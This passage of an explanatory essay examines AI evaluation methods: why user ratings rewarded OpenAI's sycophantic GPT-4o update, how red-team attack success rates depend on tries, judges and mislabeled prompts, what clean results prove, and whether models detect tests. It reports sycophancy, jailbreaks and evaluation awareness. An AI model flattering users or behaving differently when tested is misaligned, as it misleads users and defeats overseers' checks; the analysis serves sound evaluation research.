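Of the studies so far, this one shows the clearest disagreement between ratings and outcome, because the same answers raised the ratings and worsened the outcome. But participants only reported what they were willing to do, and the researchers would have had to follow them for weeks to learn what they did. Repairing a conflict is also not always the better outcome, since some people who ask for advice really have been wronged. In a stronger study, researchers would use cases where independent judges agree that the user was at fault, and would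 later ask the other person whether things had improved.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI faced the same conflict in a product that 500 million people used every week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company came to release an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, it ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. It judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users of the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good.

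The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training. If a model is trained to earn more thumbs-up and the company then judges it by counting thumbs-up, neither step will catch a fault that users enjoy. An independent test would have needed to measure something other than thumbs-up. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its researchers had discussed the risk.

The objections came from expert testers, experienced employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

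OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which Willison quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began testing for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback.

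This account comes from OpenAI itself, which published it within a week of withdrawing the update and called it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report how many people took part in the A/B test or how strongly they preferred the new model, and it did not measure whether users of the update made worse decisions. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the experiments on advice. It is good evidence about how much weight a company should put on user ratings, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to trust them and still concluded that following them was a mistake.

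### When preferences do track results

People's choices provide useful information about quality. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred true answers to persuasive false ones. The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study preferred GPT-3.5 to the smaller CodeLlama, and they also worked faster with it. The experts who tested GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong, which the automatic evaluations didn't detect.

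Preferences seem to match results most closely when people can check the answer. Users are unlikely to mistake a bad program for a good one if it fails when they run it, although the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study sometimes misjudged code even when they could run it.

Ratings are also more informative when people have seen the consequences before they rate. A programmer who has kept a suggestion for a minute has seen more of its effects than one who has just accepted it. The effects of most advice take longer to appear. Students can say straight after a lesson whether an AI tutor was pleasant and clear, but they won't know how much they learned until they have to solve a problem without it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a pain needs a doctor may wait days to find out whether the answer was right.

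Using expert raters is the least dependable of these conditions. Expertise helps people find mistakes in an answer, as the factual errors that the crowd missed on Arena suggest. But the developers in Becker and colleagues' study were experts in their own code, could check the results and felt the consequences in their daily work, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The economists and machine-learning experts, who hadn't done the work, were further off.

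The developers could see that the finished code was good, but they couldn't see how the same day would have gone without AI. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' participants accurately predicted how long a task would take on their own (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7) but underestimated how long it would take with AI (43.3 seconds, against an actual 86.2).

Voters on Arena compare two answers, which gives them everything they need to choose when the answer is all they wanted, as with a birthday poem. But when they want to use the answer for something else, such as repairing a program or settling an argument, they have to guess which one will help more.

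### Isn't satisfaction enough?

A developer of AI systems could reply that none of this matters much, because people are entitled to decide what they want from a product. Nobody expects a novel to make its readers more productive, for example. A researcher who tells satisfied users that a product isn't serving them needs a good argument.

For many uses, such as jokes, stories and pleasant conversation, satisfaction is most of the outcome. It also has some value at work. A ten-second wait for every reply is annoying even if the work takes no longer overall, so the programmers who gave the larger CodeLlama lower ratings had a real complaint. A developer who knows that AI makes a task slower, but uses it because the work is less tiring, has made a reasonable trade-off.

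The developers in the 2025 trial, by contrast, were satisfied with AI partly because they wanted to work faster and wrongly believed that it helped them do so. A fair test would be to show each developer their own times and ask again whether they prefer to work with AI. We should respect the preference of anyone who still does, but if a developer changes their mind, the first rating did not measure what that developer cared about.

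Researchers can also measure preferences by asking people how much they would pay. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and respondents had nothing at stake. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents will lose access for a month. That would discourage exaggeration, but people who overestimate the benefit would still offer too much.

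User ratings are weakest as evidence of good advice when the advice affects somebody else. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, the person who rated the answer was one party to a quarrel, but the other person, who may have been waiting for an apology, did not rate it. Averaging more user ratings would still leave such people out. A company can report that its users are satisfied, but to claim that its advice is good, it has to find out what happened to both people.

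## When can two attack success rates be compared?

User ratings are a poor way to detect misuse, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam will be pleased if it helps. Developers look for such failures by red teaming instead, and many report an attack success rate. Whether a lower rate means a safer system depends on what each team counted.

### Finding a fault and counting faults

A red team needs only one reproducible case to show that a fault exists. If a tester gets a customer-service bot to reveal another customer's address, the company has something to fix, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes the team's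 work as imitating real attacks on complete systems, beyond what safety benchmarks cover.

Measuring how common faults are is harder than finding them, because it requires a defined population of requests and attackers. A good tester looks where faults seem likely and, after finding one, tries similar requests, so the share of attempts that succeed depends heavily on the tester's choices. Suppose one team finds twelve faults in system A in a month, and another finds four in system B in an afternoon. Both teams have learned something useful, but the counts don't show which system is safer. Even finding no faults wouldn't prove that a system has none.

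Real exercises differ at least as much as these two. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined public accounts of six exercises, on systems that included GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Some teams looked for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two of the accounts describe six or seven months of testing before release. Some experts, but no crowdworkers or visitors, could use versions of the model without safeguards. Testers with little time sometimes kept attacking one area because harmful outputs were easy to produce in it, so harder areas may have gone untested.

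Only half of the accounts included examples of the harmful outputs, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". But they also found that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their evidence supports using red teaming to find faults, but gives good reason not to compare results from different exercises. This evidence comes from what companies had published by early 2024, and the companies' private testing may have been more consistent.

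### What a threat model specifies

Computer security specialists use a threat model to describe the attacks a system should withstand. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to red teaming. Their threat model has three parts, which a team should define before it calculates an attack success rate. The test can only use a stand-in for each part.

| Part of the threat model | What it defines | Stand-in used in the test |
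|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses count as undesirable | The judge |
| Distribution of goals | Which harmful requests attackers make, and how often | The prompt set |
| Conditions | What attackers know, what they can access and how much they can spend | The attack method, system settings and number of tries |

These parts, together with a rule for counting successes, define what an observed attack success rate is meant to estimate. This quantity, called the estimand and written α, is the probability that an attacker working under the stated conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution.

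Two attack success rates support a claim about which system is safer if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate estimates its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be incoherent, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help. If the trial compared three-year survival on both drugs but recorded some deaths wrongly, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement would be faulty.

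Rates that fail these requirements may still put two systems in the right order. But a reader can't assume that they do.

### One try against 392

A 2023 comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 shows how incoherence arises. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. For each prompt, they generated one final response with the older method and 392 with the new one, eight under each of 49 system settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this procedure gives a success rate only modestly lower than counting a prompt as a success if any of its responses succeeds.

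If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with the number of tries.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
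| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

So the 89% is an estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is an estimate of how often a single response does. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. A fair comparison would use the same number of tries for both methods.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that the rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. They also tested a smaller Llama 2 model on 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, without any attack method. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of 50 responses succeeded. The best of the 17 attack methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model scored 88%, also using about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.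 But the result suggests that much of the 88% came from the number of tries, and a new attack method should at least have to do better than repeating the original prompt.

### The order can change with the number of tries

Two systems with the same attack success rate for one try can have very different rates over many tries. Suppose a red team has 100 goals. Against system A, every goal has a 10% chance of success on each try. Against system B, ten goals always succeed and the other 90 never do. Both systems have a 10% rate for a single try. With 50 tries per goal, the share of goals that succeed at least once rises to 99.5% against A but stays at 10% against B.

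The number of tries per goal can also change which of two attack methods has the higher success rate. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one method trailed another on GPT-4.1-mini with one try per goal but led it with 15. They estimate how the chance of success varies across goals and use this to predict the rate for a larger number of tries. From 100 tries per goal, they predicted the rate for 1,000 with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction applies only to the goals, attack method, system and judge that produced the data. If a team publishes the number of successes and tries for each goal, other researchers can at least calculate the rates they need.

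The threat model should determine how many tries to count. If anyone can send a system thousands of automated requests, a single-try rate greatly understates the risk. But if the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, a rate for 1,000 tries is based on more tries than an attacker could easily make.

Researchers sometimes use the same name for different counting rules. Suppose a team applies three attack templates to the same 100 goals. The templates succeed on 20, 25 and 30 goals respectively, and at least one template succeeds on 50 of the goals. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the "Top-1" rate would be 50%, because a goal counts if any attack on it succeeds. In the paper that introduced the tool GPTFuzzer, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best template, which is 30% here. That figure is probably a little high if the team picked the template using the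 same 100 goals, for the same reason that the best of several private variants on Arena gets an inflated score. Testing the chosen template on new goals would correct this.

### When the "harmful" prompts are harmless

Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts that were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI providers, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded on the first try with no attack. In some categories, between 80% and 94% did. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those categories, or many of the prompts didn't break the policies.

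Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts in the "Political Activities" category, as evidence that attackers could get round OpenAI's ban on such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, without giving it enough information to do so. Llama 3 replied to one by asking which issues the campaign wanted to cover.

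A stricter reader might count more of the seven borderline cases as violations, because the policy forbids helping with a banned activity as well as carrying it out. Ten prompts can't show what share of the whole set is faulty, but they are enough to undermine the conclusion about political activities, which rests on these ten.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories of harm. If attacks succeed on 60% of the prompts about crime and 30% of those about hate speech, the system may have weaker safeguards against crime, or the hate-speech prompts may be harder to get answered. Red teams rarely match the difficulty of prompts across categories. If they drew each category's prompts at random from the harmful requests that users really make, the rates would measure how often the system complies with each kind of request in ordinary use.

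### Why refusing too much looks safe

Harmless prompts in a test set bias the comparison toward systems that refuse too much. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts labeled harmful are actually harmless. System A refuses the 70 harmful ones and answers the rest, while system B refuses all 100. If the judge counts every answer as a success for the attacker, A's attack success rate is 30% and B's is 0%, even though they are equally safe and A is more useful.

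Removing the 30 prompts would give both systems a rate of 0%. That is fair to A, but it still doesn't show that B refuses harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues mention a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. When a test includes harmless questions, as *Application* recommends, a lower attack success rate is good evidence of better safeguards only if refusals of those questions haven't risen much.

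The success criterion can cause the same problem when the request really is dangerous. Most jailbreaking studies count a reply as safe only if it refuses. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A reply that warns which ones to keep apart could prevent an accident, but a judge that checks only for refusal would count it as a successful attack. Whether it should count as one depends on how much harm the information could do and how easy it is to find elsewhere, and the team has to decide this before testing.

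### How judge errors change the rate

Even with good prompts and a clear success criterion, the judge will make mistakes. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. With one try per goal, a proportion α of attacks succeed and the judge catches TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly flags FPR of them. Adding the two gives the rate that the team should expect to report:

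expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems. The judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's responses, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge catches (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
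| Failed attacks the judge flags (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

For A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. B looks much less safe, although the systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for α:

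α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed.

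The same algebra applies when a system's attack success rate must stay below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit. If attacks may succeed at most 5% of the time, the judge's rate may be at most 19% for system A and 33% for system B, given the judge's error rates on each. A team that required the judge's rate to be below 5% would reject both systems even if no attack had succeeded.

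### What the correction costs

The correction makes the result less precise, because the team has to estimate the judge's error rates as well. Suppose the judge assesses 400 responses from system B and reports a success rate of 60%. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either side of 60%, which excludes the true value. Suppose people have also labelled another 100 successful and 100 failed attacks to estimate the error rates. The corrected rate is then 50%, and Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an interval of about 12 points either side.

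If those people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from B, they could have estimated its attack success rate to within about 7 percentage points without the judge. With a judge this inaccurate, the correction saves work only if the team can reuse its estimates of the judge's error rates, for example on the next ten systems it tests.

Reusing a judge's error rates is risky, because the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates for one agent can't in general be applied to another, because they can depend on the steps each agent takes. The Claude example is better evidence, because an AI system drafted or edited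 the whole paper, including the proofs, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method with live judges. It is safest to label some responses from every system in the comparison.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that really are successful attacks. For system B, the precision is 45/60, or 75%, so the corrected rate is 45%. That is closer to the true rate than 60% is, but still too low, because the calculation removes false alarms without adding back the successes that the judge missed. In that study, the correction worked reasonably well for a classifier (a program trained specifically to detect harmful responses) that flagged too many responses. It didn't help with general language models acting as judges, because their main mistake was missing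 real successes.

### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a widely used program that sends many kinds of attack to a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's own judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had both Garak's judges and a language model judge them. In 22 of 25 attack categories, Garak's judge and the language model disagreed about more than 5% of the responses, and in six they disagreed about more than half.

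To find out which judge was right, the researchers used another language model as a reference. In the 22 categories, it agreed with the language-model judge 89% of the time and with Garak's judges 72% of the time. Garak's judges did better in four categories, so replacing them all would make some results worse. The reference is imperfect. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but the human was one of the researchers, and the reference may make the same mistakes as the language-model judge.

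Erez and colleagues also report that a success rate can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. This is closer to a worst case than a typical error, because they base the range on how often the judge disagreed with the reference, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in the success rate.

Disagreement between judges about individual responses can change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer instead of Haiku.

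Judge errors also matter more as the number of tries increases. Suppose a system never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. With 392 tries per goal, the judge would flag at least one response for 98% of the goals, and the system would appear almost defenceless. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because a judge tends to treat similar refusals alike, so its mistakes aren't random.

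*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks which make very many attempts gained much of their apparent success from the judge's false alarms. For the study, people labelled more than 6,000 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Measured against those labels, four widely used safety judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This overstates how often the judges are wrong overall, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But mistakes about flagged responses matter most, because those are the responses that make up an attack success rate. A team could have a person check one flagged response for each goal, which is far less work than checking every attempt.

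### When a fixed protocol is enough

Shared test suites such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench are meant to make results comparable by fixing the procedure. If two systems face the same prompts and attacks, with the same number of tries and the same judge, nobody can make one look safer by changing the counting rule. Many other faults in the test should affect both systems in roughly the same way.

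The formula for judge error supports this argument. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the system with the higher true attack success rate will also have the higher expected measured rate. For example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, true rates of 20% and 40% give expected measured rates of 42% and 54%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

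Chouldechova and colleagues reply that standardisation is not enough, because the same judge can have different error rates on different systems. The 46% and 60% in their example could come from a fully standardised test. They suggest HarmBench as a possible real case. Its developers noticed that attack success rates fell when models wrote longer responses, so they fixed the length. Adding text to the end of a harmful response rarely makes it harmless, so the judge was probably missing more successes in long responses. Fixing the length makes the comparison more even but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

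They also argue that the procedures don't always have to be identical. To compare how often a system produces toxic speech in English and French, a team needs the same definition of toxic speech for both languages but different prompts, and perhaps different judges.

A large gap between two attack success rates is easier to trust than a small one. If a fixed protocol gives rates of 5% and 60%, differences in judge error are unlikely to explain the result unless the judge is very poor, but they could explain all of a gap between 46% and 60%. The comparison is also easier to trust when a developer tests two versions of one model that write in much the same way. New safety training may still change how a model declines requests, which could confuse the judge, so the developer should label a sample from each version.

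A fixed protocol also limits what the result means. A protocol that allows one try per goal can show which system better resists someone who tries once, but the other system might do better against someone who tries a hundred times.

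## What does a clean red-team result say about behaviour in use?

A system can behave badly in use even if none of the red team's attacks worked. Its failures may be too rare to appear in the test, attackers may try something the team didn't, or the system may detect the test and behave differently because of it.

### How rare could the failures be?

If a system gives safe answers to 520 harmful prompts, the number in the public set AdvBench, a high failure rate on such prompts is implausible, but the rate may not be zero. A system that fails on one such prompt in a thousand would still answer all 520 safely 59% of the time.

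To find out how high is too high, call the true rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate compatible with a clean sheet is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

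p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. Kaur (2026) applies it to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

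An upper bound of 0.57% is about one failure in 174. If a service receives 100,000 requests of the same kind in a month, the clean test is still compatible with up to about 570 failures.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but prompt sets often contain many rewordings of a few prompts. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

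The bound also covers only requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. Some difference is expected, because most users aren't attacking the system. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

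### How far should a clean sheet change anyone's mind?

A developer may claim that new safety training has halved the failure rate. To judge how well a clean sheet supports the lower rate over the higher one, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other:

likelihood ratio = (1 − higher rate)^n / (1 − lower rate)^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely under either rate, so it should not change anyone's view of which is right. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favours the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. The table applies this calculation to 520 prompts, starting from even odds between the two rates.

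| Rates compared | Clean sheet at the higher rate | Clean sheet at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same 520 prompts give strong evidence about a common failure but almost none about a rare one. Making the higher rate ten times less likely, relative to the lower one, takes 458 prompts for the first pair of rates, 4,602 for the second and 46,049 for the third. Nobody has good figures for how often systems would give catastrophic help, but if they would do so for one request in 100,000, the same tenfold change would take about 460,000 prompts. Kaur suggests that developers stop enlarging prompt sets for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

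Kaur also claims that, when a harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts still favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. A clean result favours the lower rate more strongly. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure counts against the system, multiplying the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

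### Would the test have caught an unsafe system?

A skilled attacker who adjusts each attempt to the last reply can learn far more than a fixed list of prompts. But the attacker's failure is informative only if the same attacker would usually have succeeded against an unsafe system and usually failed against a safe one. The likelihood ratio for one unsuccessful campaign is:

(1 − success rate on unsafe systems) / (1 − success rate on safe systems)

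If a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, it is 0.11 times as likely to fail against an unsafe system as against a safe one (0.1/0.9). A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 clean results to give the same ratio when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. A second team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but against 85% of safe ones, perhaps because it counts any rude reply as a success. Its ratio is only 0.67, so its failure is weaker evidence of safety. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of system, its failure would not help tell them apart, even if its attack success rate were high.

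A red-team campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Treating the attempts as independent trials would give an unjustified upper bound of 3%. A repeat trial requires new people who start without the first team's notes. After five such campaigns without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is still 45%, so the result is reassuring only when there is separate evidence that these teams catch unsafe systems.

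A developer can estimate how often a red-team procedure catches a fault by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch the faults. It is harder to estimate how often a procedure gives the right result on safe systems, because someone must first establish that a system is safe.

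Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may benefit if developers decide they need skilled attackers as well as prompt lists. This possible conflict of interest matters little for the formulas, which Kaur admits are elementary and anyone can check. It matters more for the inputs, because the failure rates are assumptions and the success rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are illustrative and don't describe any real team.

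### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating its chance of producing a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each prompt in a small test and used the highest estimates to predict the highest chances in a much larger set.

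Their method relies on a pattern in extreme values. When each chance is written as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁶ for one in a million, the exponent for the riskiest prompt in their data tended to shrink toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grew tenfold. The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt | How the figure is obtained |
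|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 10,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, or 1 in 340 | forecast |

The exponent falls by a quarter at each step. Jones and colleagues apply a transformation that makes this pattern a straight line, then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's models, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within that margin. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but finding no failures in 900 requests gives no forecast on its own. Underestimates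 are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average request.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, but a real attacker would accept any wording. In a smaller check that counted a broader range of answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

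A harmful answer can be likely across many people's requests even when no single request looks risky, because small chances add up, as they do when one attacker tries repeatedly. Jones and colleagues' forecasts include this total risk. But their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a popular service handles billions. They also drew the requests for the test and the forecast from the same source, and none of the simulated attackers learned from a refusal.

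### Why fixed attack sets age

Real attackers learn, and so do developers once a prompt set is public. Developers can train a model to refuse those prompts, or the model may learn them from web pages that discuss them. The score then improves whether or not the model resists other prompts, much as an Arena score can improve when a developer trains on the site's conversations.

Kaur therefore distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and recommends reporting results on new families of attack alongside results on known ones. If a model resists 98% of the attacks in a public set and 97% of newly devised ones, its training has probably generalised. If it resists only 70% of the new ones, the 98% mostly reflects familiarity with the public set. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep some prompts secret. This slows the problem, but secret prompts also become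 outdated because attackers keep inventing new attacks.

An old set of red-team prompts can still help check whether a fault the developer fixed has returned in a new version of a model, but it can't show how the model would fare against someone who has read about the fix.

### Hours to the first failure

Another approach is to let experts attack however they like and record how long they take to succeed. For certain kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red team took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Every system the institute tested still had some way round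 its safeguards, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, explains that developers have hardened their models against a subset of misuse, and that other requests take about ten minutes. This is why a model can look robust in its developer's report, yet users can post embarrassing failures on social media within days. Times also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to five hours. More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

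Safeguards are meant to make misuse harder, and the hours experts need to break them measure this more directly than the share of listed requests a model refuses. But the time from a single campaign is a very noisy measurement. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour and attacks two equally strong models once each, one model will last at least ten times as long as the other in 18% of such comparisons, and at least 40 times as long in 5%. Expert work is probably less erratic than that, and a 40-fold difference that fits a trend over several generations is hard to attribute to luck. Establishing a tenfold difference between two providers would take more than one campaign on each.

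A team that runs out of time can also use the rule of three. After 60 hours without success, the upper bound is 3/60 successes an hour, or one every 20 hours. This assumes that the team's chances don't improve with practice, but they usually do, so the bound is optimistic.

People who broke last year's model bring that experience to this year's, so an increase in the time they need to break it may understate how much the safeguards have improved. But these times measure how long the first person takes to find an attack. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it in minutes until the developer notices.

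### Can models tell a test from real use?

If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, more prompts and better attackers don't make a clean red-team result a better guide to its behaviour in use. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model a record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use.

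*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test conversations from real ones, using 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. Each model's result is the chance that it gives a random test conversation a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found results of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in that 2025 study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

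Small choices in the method affect these figures. Every model that Li and colleagues checked was more likely to classify a conversation as real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores, a share that should have been zero. The wording of the questions also matters, and a set that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. So a difference of a few hundredths between models in different studies means little.

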